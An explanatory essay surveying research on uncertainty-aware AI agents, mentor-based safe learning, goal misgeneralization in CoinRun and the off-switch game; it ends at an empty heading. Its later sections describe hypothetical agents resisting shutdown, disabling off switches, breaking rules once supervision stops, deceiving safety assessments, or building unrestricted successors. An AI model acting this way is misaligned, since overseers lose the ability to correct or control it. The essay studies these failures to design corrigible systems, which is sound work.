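# Do learning agents that model their own uncertainty make AI safer, and do safety and capability work conflict?

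## What is an uncertainty-aware learning agent, and what is the dispute about?

A learning agent is an AI system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour based on the results. One example is a program that plays thousands of games and gradually favours the moves that won. Another is a large language model (the kind of neural network behind a chatbot) when it writes code, runs the tests and tries something else after a failure. An uncertainty-aware agent is a learning agent that also represents how unsure it is and lets that affect what it does. Supporters expect such agents to be safer, because an agent that recognises that it is unsure can hand a decision to a person before it does damage. Critics answer that the same skill makes an agent learn faster and act more effectively, and that an effective agent with the wrong aims is worse than a less effective one.

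### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a household robot makes coffee for a new lodger. For simplicity, assume there are only two types of lodger, one who takes milk on 80% of mornings and one who takes it on 20%. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to each. Its uncertainty about which type she is is called epistemic uncertainty, and observing her on more mornings will reduce it. But even with years of records, the robot would predict her choice wrongly about one morning in five, because her choice varies by chance. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more evidence does not reduce it.

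Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It takes the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence (the prior) and gives the probability after it (the posterior):

P(h | evidence) = P(evidence | h) × P(h) / P(evidence)

On the first morning, the lodger takes milk. The posterior probability that she is a milk drinker is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.8. She takes milk again on the second morning, and the same calculation with 0.8 as the prior gives about 0.94. The robot then forecasts milk on the third morning with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 76%.

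*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to split the uncertainty in such a forecast into its two parts. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The forecast's entropy is the average entropy under each hypothesis (the aleatoric part) plus the amount by which the hypotheses disagree (the epistemic part). Before the first cup, the robot's forecast is fifty-fifty, so its entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. After two cups with milk, the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.07 bits, while the aleatoric part is still 0.72.

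The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is less solid than the arithmetic suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model's inputs. If the lodger drinks her coffee black after a bad night, a robot with access to her sleep records could learn to predict what looked like chance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, extend the point to agents that talk to people, which can ask "milk today?" and so remove uncertainty that no amount of past data could. They also show that respectable definitions contradict each other. If a learner has narrowed its beliefs to two hypotheses, one predicting "yes" with certainty and the other "no", its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between hypotheses,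 but close to its minimum when defined by the number of hypotheses left. And in experiments they cite, estimates of the two kinds rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The distinction is still a good guide to what an agent should do next, but an estimate labelled "epistemic" may be measuring something else.

### How neural networks estimate their uncertainty

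The robot had two hypotheses to compare, but a modern neural network has millions or billions of adjustable weights. Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian sum over all their possible settings, so engineers use approximations that take less computation.

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the network's own output. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and a language model gives one to each possible next piece of text, so a nearly even spread of probabilities can signal uncertainty. But a single trained network contains no competing hypotheses. As Lin and colleagues point out, the entropy formula therefore counts all of its uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the network just lacks a fact. A language model may also split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which looks like doubt but only reflects different phrasings of the same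 answer.

An ensemble restores the rival hypotheses by using several networks. Engineers train the networks for the same task from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles of whole networks as the gold standard, but each network needs a full training run, which takes a lot of computation for the largest language models.

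Approximate Bayesian methods aim for the same result with one network by keeping a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg cite studies that used far more computation to get much closer to the exact distribution, and found that shortcuts like these often gave substantially different results.

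Finally, one can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes very little computation and no access to the model's internals. The model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number tends to be high and round. A more careful variant asks the original question many times and counts how often the answers agree in meaning.

Whichever method produces the confidence estimates, the first thing to check is their calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain that among the statements to which a system assigns a probability of 89% to 91%, roughly 90% should turn out to be true. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p that the system reports. The usual measure, expected calibration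 error, is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If someone has milk on 80% of mornings, a robot that predicts "80% milk" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which mornings it is more likely to get wrong. Calibration at each step also doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a task of two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 50% at each step is calibrated, and multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance of finishing. But the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. An agent's errors are usually linked, because each step builds on the ones before.

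### What an agent can be unsure of, and what it can do about it

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes another coffee robot, one that learned its job on a counter that was always clear. One day a vase is in the way. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use, and it can leave the robot unsure of several things at once.

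Some of the robot's uncertainties concern the world, such as whether the vase is heavy or will topple. Others concern its goal. Plaut stresses that the training data fit equally well with breaking a vase being bad, good or neutral. To settle the question, the robot would have to learn what people want; a better theory of how vases fall would not help. The robot can also be unsure of its own competence, such as whether its arm can get past the vase without knocking it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between monitoring what one knows and controlling what one does next. An agent may recognize the limits of its competence and still carry on regardless.

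It is useful to distinguish uncertainty about the world, the goal and the agent's own competence, because evidence about one is little help in judging the others. A robot could predict exactly where a vase will land without knowing whether anyone minds. Most of the estimation methods above were developed on factual questions with a single right answer, and their results there do not show that they would detect a mistaken goal.

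An uncertain agent can ask a person or policy, called its mentor, for help. Leaving the decision to the mentor is called deferral. The agent can also stop and wait for help. It can avoid the vase by taking a longer route or falling back on a routine it has reason to trust. Or it can explore, which means acting partly to learn from the result, for example by giving the vase a small push.

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) state the Bayesian rule that an agent should gather more information only when its expected value outweighs the trouble of getting it. The first robot can apply this rule with simple arithmetic. Suppose a question annoys the lodger 30% as much as a wrong cup does. The robot should then ask whenever its guess has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. On the first morning that chance is 50%, so it asks. On the second morning it forecasts milk with 68%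 probability, which leaves a 32% chance of being wrong, so it asks again. By the third morning the chance has fallen to about 24%, so it pours without asking.

Some mistakes, such as breaking a vase, cannot be undone. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an overseer cannot decide when to step in from a calibrated risk of failure alone. An agent may be equally likely to open the wrong file or email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. They recommend using the expected benefit of intervening now minus the expected benefit of letting the agent continue.

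An agent can use the same uncertainty estimate for caution or exploration. High epistemic uncertainty about the vase is a reason to avoid it, but also a reason to touch it, because touching it reduces the uncertainty. Whether the agent tends to avoid or explore depends on whether its designers make it value an uncertain option below its average estimate (pessimism) or above it (optimism).

### The two disputes

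Plaut argues that this skill makes agents safer. Developers are unlikely to release a system that misbehaves throughout training, so when a released system misbehaves, the cause is probably some difference between training and use. No training set can cover every situation, especially those that did not yet exist during training, and constant human supervision does not scale. The remaining option is to build agents that notice unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it comes, so that one person could supervise many agents. Plaut acknowledges exceptions, including faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and harm caused by interactions between individually safe agents.

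One objection is that an agent with bad aims could misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut concedes that it probably would, but replies that the method belongs in training, where the designer can make the agent unsure of its true objective and so give it a reason to ask. This narrows the claim a good deal, since uncertainty protects people if training instils the right kind but offers much less protection if training has already gone wrong.

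Critics can draw on the advocates' own writing. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue for Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that puts probability distributions over a network's weights. They recommend it for safety because a system can defer to a human expert when its uncertainty is high. They also write that it "can elevate the capabilities of deep learning" by learning from less data, picking out the most informative examples to learn from, and adapting to new domains. An agent with those advantages is better at pursuing whatever goal it has.

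The second, wider dispute is about whether safety research and capability research in general help or hinder each other. Some researchers worry about capability externalities, which are general gains in what AI can do that safety work causes as a side effect. Others hold that safety research needs capable systems to study, or that a system that does what people want is bound to be more useful as well. Uncertainty estimation is a convenient test case for this dispute because hardly anyone denies that it can improve both safety and capability.

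### A short history of the first dispute

Researchers had identified both benefits and risks of this work by June 2020, when Critch and Krueger listed calibrated confidence reports second among twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They wanted a calibrated forecast of whether a powerful system was aligned with human interests before anyone deployed it. Once in use, the system could be required to shut down or act conservatively whenever its confidence in its own alignment was low. Calibration would also help make better use of limited human feedback, even if it only let the system choose questions slightly better than at random. But they warned that the methods might speed up technology and then fail on the most powerful systems, for instance because a system able to plan a deception could fool the safety assessment.

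In *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* (January 2022), Marius Hobbhahn explained that he had begun a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning for the sake of AI safety but no longer thought it a likely route. He argued that Bayesian versions of large networks took a lot of compute and usually arrived years after the originals, and that plain ensembles often gave uncertainty estimates that were as good or better. Finally, even if the methods improved, measuring precisely that a very capable system was misaligned would not make it aligned.

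Sebastian Farquhar, then at Oxford, replied that he had started his own doctorate from the same reasoning and shared the doubts about long-term safety, but he was less ready to dismiss the approach. He noted that many of the feared failures involve dangerous mistaken generalization, and that probability theory still describes the correct way to learn from evidence. He also questioned whether ensembles were a rival, since they may work because they approximate the Bayesian sum. Another researcher in the exchange thought the field was wrong to test its tools on prediction tasks with plentiful data, when uncertainty matters most to a system that has little data and must decide how to act.

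The debate continued after Hobbhahn raised his doubts. In a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) proposed seeking numerical safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors. Papamarkou and colleagues opened their 2024 position paper with a test in which they gave two chatbots the textual formula for sulfuric acid and asked whether the compound was called osmium tetroxide. Both wrongly said yes, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and Llama-2-70B with 90%.

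That November a group of Bayesian researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to assess their field. In *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues report that participants acknowledged that Bayesian methods often underdeliver in practice and that other techniques can sometimes supply the uncertainty estimates. The benefit participants considered unique to the Bayesian approach was updating a model on new data without completely retraining it. This is awkward for the safety argument, because efficient updating is close to what the critics mean by a gain in capability.

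By May 2026 some researchers wanted to move Bayesian reasoning out of the neural network. In a second position paper, Papamarkou and a largely different team call the value of Bayesian methods inside language models unclear. They propose leaving the models as they are and putting the Bayesian reasoning in a separate control layer, which tracks beliefs about the task and decides when to call a tool, ask a person or stop. This division of labour is attractive but so far untried. Lin and colleagues found no agent system that implements it among the 120 core papers in their survey.

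## Can an agent learn safely when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Most learning programs improve by making mistakes, which is fine when the worst result is a lost game. A surgical robot or a self-driving car cannot learn that way outside the laboratory, where some mistakes cannot be undone. Plaut proposes that such an agent should notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help before it acts. Researchers have proved that such agents can learn safely under strong assumptions, and experiments with a video game show how hard one of those assumptions is to meet.

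### Why more training does not settle every case

Plaut starts his argument from distribution shift and cites real failures. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona hit a pedestrian, partly because its software could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

Better data might have prevented both failures, and Plaut accepts that varied training helps. The coffee robot's designers could add vases to its training, but the robot might then encounter something else it wasn't trained on, such as a laptop or a sleeping cat, and it would again need a person to tell it what to do.

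### Heaven or Hell

An agent that cannot ask for help has to try actions to learn what they do. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a tiny example called the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why that cannot be safe. On its first step, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads permanently to Heaven, where every later step earns a reward of 1, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where every later step earns 0.

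Over 1,000 steps, an agent that chooses wrongly loses 999 units of reward, and it can't know which choice is wrong until it has chosen. This loss is the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy (here, one that knows the way to Heaven). A cleverer learning rule doesn't help, because the agent has to choose before it can learn anything. An agent that always picks the first action does perfectly in one world and as badly as possible in the world where the two actions are swapped. An agent that tosses a coin loses about 500 on average in both.

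Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error. Some proofs return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious version of the assumption judges the agent only on how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped where every action earns the same low reward is performing perfectly, because it has no better option.

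Without such an assumption, searching for the best policy can destroy the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that any agent certain to eventually learn an optimal policy, whatever its environment, must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

Engineers who work on safe reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, with limits on dangerous behaviour) usually aim for fewer accidents instead of none. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) train a "safety critic", a network that predicts how much harm an action will lead to. They make it more pessimistic where it is uncertain, and most of all where it also predicts high harm. In one simulated task, a car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards. The average safety cost per run was 6.0 with their method, compared with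 9.5 for an agent that had no safety constraint, and reward was slightly higher. A critic that was pessimistic everywhere lowered the safety cost to 5.6, but its agent got less reward. This is useful progress where accidents are tolerable, but the simulated car learned about the hazards partly by running into them, and an agent facing Heaven or Hell cannot learn that way.

### What a mentor adds

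An agent can get the missing information from someone who already knows what to do. In the model that Plaut and colleagues study, the agent can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the difference between its reward and the reward the mentor would have received from the same starting point, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect.

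A mentor alone is not enough. In the real world an agent never meets exactly the same situation twice, so without some way to reuse old answers it would have to ask every time. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice from one situation stays nearly as good in a similar one. For two situations s and s′ and some constant c:

loss from following the advice for s′ in s ≤ c × distance(s, s′)

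For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm spot with the same density and location.

At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers. It then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it acts on its own prediction, though it occasionally asks at random to keep learning. For example, a coffee robot might predict that its mentor would reach straight across the counter. If the mentor has only ever done that on clear counters, a counter with a vase on it is too far from all of them, so the robot asks.

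Plaut and colleagues prove that this agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, so its average loss per step and the rate at which it asks both shrink towards zero. As far as they know, nobody had proved this before for an agent that faces an unlimited number of situations, can make irreversible mistakes and never gets a reset.

Besides local generalization, the proof assumes that the agent observes its situation fully and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn from examples. (Technically, the family has finite VC dimension, or finite Littlestone dimension if an adversary can choose each situation exactly.) Local generalization and the simple family are both necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily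 complicated, then in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help at a rate that never approaches zero or face near-certain catastrophe, even when the mentor never fails and the advice carries over between similar situations. A simple policy doesn't help either if advice fails to carry over.

The 2024 paper also measures success in a way that suits irreversible harm. It multiplies together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, whereas most learning theory adds up rewards. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so the total risk has to be small, not just the average error rate. The algorithm achieves this by using a stricter standard of familiarity the longer it is going to run. Its total risk beyond the mentor's then falls towards zero as the planned running time grows.

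How quickly the agent becomes self-sufficient depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound on questions allows the agent to ask on about 3% of a million steps if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. Even a small camera image has thousands of dimensions. These are worst-case figures, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent that starts with recorded examples could do much better. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their result shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but it gives no reason to expect this within a useful time.

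The agent must also measure similarity without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

Plaut also describes work with Sarah Liaw on an agent that has no mentor to ask but can fall back on a safe routine that earns zero reward. Its trained routine earns a positive reward in familiar situations, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If the trained routine earns 0.5 in a familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance from that situation, then trying the routine at distance 0.7 can lose at most 0.2. The agent experiments only where losses are limited in this way, and returns to the safe routine wherever the evidence shows that the trained one does harm.

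Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent's average shortfall against the best possible policy also shrinks to zero. But their proof assumes that situations arrive independently of one another, so a mistake can be very harmful but cannot trap the agent in a worse future the way Hell does. The gradual-change assumption also fails at a cliff edge, unless the agent's measure of distance somehow puts one step before the edge far from one step past it.

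### Agents that assume the worst

Another group of theorems uses pessimism instead of the similarity measure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent with a large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive if it acts in a certain way. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

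Suppose a delivery robot knows that its usual route earns 0.7. One world-model, with 80% probability, predicts that a new shortcut would earn 0.9, and another, with 20% probability, predicts 0.1. The shortcut earns 0.74 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β at 95%, the robot must consider both models. The shortcut's worst case is then 0.1, so the robot keeps to its usual route. With β at 50%, it would consider only the first model and take the shortcut.

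A pessimistic agent rarely experiments, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. To decide whether to let the mentor act, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate for acting itself by more than a random margin. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

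The safety result is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. It covers any event whose computational complexity is below a limit that the designers choose when they set up the world-models. If β is high enough, the agent will almost certainly never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to describe the event, which matters because nobody can list every possible disaster in advance. However, the agent considers so many world-models that the calculation is intractable in general. The performance theorem also doesn't bound how long the agent needs to catch up with its mentor.

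### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler pessimistic agent and proved how fast it learns. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of a Bayesian agent. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment a computer program could simulate, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight.

Ebtekar and Cohen then change the range of rewards that the agent considers possible. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's hypotheses include a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The effect is similar to golden handcuffs, a pay deal so generous that an employee won't risk leaving. Experience leads the agent to expect rewards near the top of the real range, so it has little to gain from a change and, under some of its hypotheses, a great deal to lose.

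The agent rates a plan by its value, an average of expected future rewards that gives more weight to the near future. A constant reward has a value equal to that reward. Suppose the agent's current plan yields a steady 0.9, and the worst reward it can imagine, −L, is −1,000. A new scheme has a 99.9% chance of yielding the maximum reward of 1 at every step and a 0.1% chance of yielding −1,000 at every step. Its value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about zero, so the agent turns it down and keeps its steady 0.9. If the worst reward it could imagine were 0, the scheme would have a value of 0.999 and the agent would take it.

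Sometimes every available plan looks risky. The agent therefore has a safety trigger, which hands control to a mentor whenever the value of even its best plan is −1 or lower. Suppose the best plan has an ordinary value of 0.9 but carries a probability p of lasting catastrophe. The trigger point is where

(1 − p) × 0.9 − 1,000 × p = −1

This gives p = 1.9 / 1,000.9, or about 0.19%. The mentor acts for one step, and then the agent checks its value again. With L at 100, the mentor would take over only when the risk reached about 1.9%, so a larger L makes the agent more cautious.

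Mentors also take over at random moments, because the agent might otherwise never discover a good strategy that a mentor knows. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentors' turns slowly get longer. The share of time that mentors spend in charge eventually falls to zero, but slowly. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), mentors would still be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

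The trigger responds to unfamiliar events because the agent's hypotheses are so varied. For any event E that has never happened, such as the first broken vase, the agent has a hypothesis in which the world behaves exactly as it has so far until E occurs, then gives a reward of −L forever after. No past observation counts against this hypothesis, so the agent cannot rule it out. If L is large enough, the value of any future that begins with E falls below −1. The agent foresees this and, if it has a better option, avoids actions that would complete E. If it has none, the trigger has already given control to a mentor.

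Ebtekar and Cohen turn this into a safety theorem. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain fixed constant C, the agent never brings about E until a mentor has done so. As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, nobody has to specify E in advance. But each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the L that the guarantee requires. An extra 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, multiplies it by roughly 10^30. With L at 1,000, the guarantee covers only events for which K(E) + C is less than 10 bits, and hardly any real disaster is so simple to describe.

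The capability theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors. Among the first T steps, the number at which the agent falls noticeably short of that mentor grows only a little faster than T^(2/3), so the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. However, the underlying bound includes the term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). With L at 1,000, this term alone is larger than T until about 2 × 10^20 steps have passed, and until then the bound doesn't rule out the agent falling short at every step. Each extra bit of protection doubles L and makes this period about 64 times longer, though the agent might learn much faster in practice than the bound guarantees.

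The design has two other limits. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so the safety theorem rules out achievements beyond all its mentors as well as disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if formal methods can first establish that those mentors are safe. The second limit is that no computer can run the exact agent, because its beliefs cover every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of reasoning well enough for engineers to adapt them, and they call for experiments to test whether a useful balance between performance and safety exists.

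### CoinRun and the agent that could not see the coin

The best experimental test of asking for help so far uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, the agent collects it about 95% of the time and appears to have learned its task. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still dodging monsters skilfully.

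In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that whenever training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in new situations.

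In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could fix this. They trained a novice with the coin always on the right, and an expert, standing in for a human mentor, with the coin in random places. They ran the novice on 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the next action. They compared methods by how often each one got the coin at a given rate of asking.

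They first measured uncertainty from the novice's action probabilities, in five ways. All five did better than no help. But the novice mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it met the coin. Next they tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what normal observations look like and gives unusual ones a high score. This did better than the action probabilities, but about the same as asking at random moments.

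Trinh and colleagues investigated why by training two more systems to decide when to ask, this time directly on the levels with moved coins. This would be cheating in a real application, but it showed what was achievable. Both systems far outperformed the earlier methods. One received the game screen as input and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the novice's internal representation of the screen. It asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

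Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's internal representation probably did not include the coin. The novice had never needed to tell the coin from the wall, so it learned to ignore the coin. This is a serious problem for the theorems about mentors, which assume that the agent can measure how far a new situation is from old ones. If an agent measured that distance using the novice's representation, a level with a moved coin would look familiar.

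Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up led by Pavel Czempin, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. An ensemble and the Deep SVDD detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones these detectors were built to find. Two simple rules did best, one of which was to ask when the probability of the agent's most probable action fell below a threshold. The same rule had done worse than asking at random moments in the 2024 experiments, so the ranking of methods seems to depend partly on how the handover works.

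The other successful rule was to ask with the same small probability at every step. The longer a level goes on, the more likely the agent is to have asked, and a long level often means that it has missed the coin. Plaut points out that the rule succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were a cliff, the agent would often die before it asked. He proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, which would be a much better test of safety.

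This particular failure can also be fixed without asking. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a little variety in training was enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that sought out the moved coin after practising on the new levels without any reward information. The original rewards fitted both goals equally well, so something in the method must have favoured the coin. These results weaken the case for asking in CoinRun, but they help less with the vase. Variety works if the designers think to vary the right thing, and practice on new levels is safe only where mistakes are harmless. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other systems, since Plaut knew of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization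 outside video games.

### Mentors and uncooperative agents

An agent that learns from a mentor inherits the mentor's faults. If the mentor breaks vases, the guarantees allow the agent to break them too. But the theorems require less of a mentor than ordinary supervision requires of a supervisor. Cohen and Hutter observe that a person watching an agent's actions may fail to recognize a sequence that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. The mentor in their theorems doesn't have to spot such sequences and only has to act safely when the agent hands over control.

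Even relying on a mentor can be difficult. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor takes over a situation that other policies have created. A pilot who would never stall a plane might still be unable to rescue one that the autopilot has stalled. Some applications have no suitable expert, so Plaut's group had language-model agents quit risky tasks instead of asking for help.

The agents in these theorems also cannot choose whether to hand over control, because their designers write the rule for doing so into the program. The rule uses the agent's real estimates. In the Golden Handcuffs agent, the planner assumes that no mentor will ever override it, so it has no incentive to prevent an override. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might still build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original could be powerless to stop the successor.

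A trained neural network may not contain a rule to ask when unsure. Plaut discusses an agent that makes paperclips within the law while people supervise it and breaks the law once they stop. He counts the end of supervision as a distribution shift, but the agent can recognize the new situation and be quite sure what to do, so a rule to ask when unsure would not stop it. Plaut wants to build in uncertainty about goals during training, but this would help only if the uncertainty lasted.

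## Does being unsure of its goal make an agent accept correction?

An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever the goal is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to protect its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agents in the mentor theorems avoid this problem because their designers wrote in a rule for handing over control. Russell and his colleagues proposed doing without the rule by giving the robot the goal of doing what a person wants, but leaving it unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

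An agent is corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change it. Researchers have argued for a decade over whether uncertainty about its goals is enough to make an agent corrigible.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out some old boxes from its owner's attic. Throwing them out is worth +10 to her if she wants the space, but −12 if they hold her family photographs. She knows which is true, but the robot doesn't. It can throw the boxes out without asking, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to either approve it or switch the robot off.

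The robot wants the best result for her. If it gives the two cases even odds, its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The last figure assumes that the owner is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is best because the robot can learn from her decision whether the action is good for her.

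Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good but could also be bad. Even a robot that is 90% sure she wants the space should wait, since acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The result depends on the robot treating the switch as a person's decision. If the switch tripped at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −1, and the robot with even odds would do better to switch itself off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would allow shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep the switch working, because it learns something when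 a person presses it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes block a good action or allow a bad one. If the owner errs with probability p, then for the robot that is 90% sure, waiting is worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 12 × p = 9 − 10.2p

Acting at once is still worth 7.8, so the robot stops deferring once p passes 1.2 / 10.2, or about 12%. The robot with even odds keeps deferring until p reaches about 45%, where the value of waiting, 5 − 11p, falls to zero. Beyond that point it switches itself off and leaves the boxes alone.

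The robot tolerates fewer errors from its owner as it grows more confident. At 99% confidence, it stops deferring to an owner who errs more than about 1.2% of the time, and at 99.9% the limit is about 0.12%. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs.

Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so we wouldn't want the car to give the child an off switch.

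They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is:

σ² × (the human's responsiveness) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how steeply the probability that she allows the action rises with its value to her. The first term therefore grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as her judgement improves. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if someone overruled it at random.

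A robot that exaggerates its uncertainty makes poor use of what it knows about its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game where it received a noisy hint about its owner's wishes. The owner did best when the robot was as uncertain as the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The safety argument therefore needs a robot with well-calibrated beliefs about what people want, which is much harder to check than calibration on factual questions.

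### Learning what the human wants

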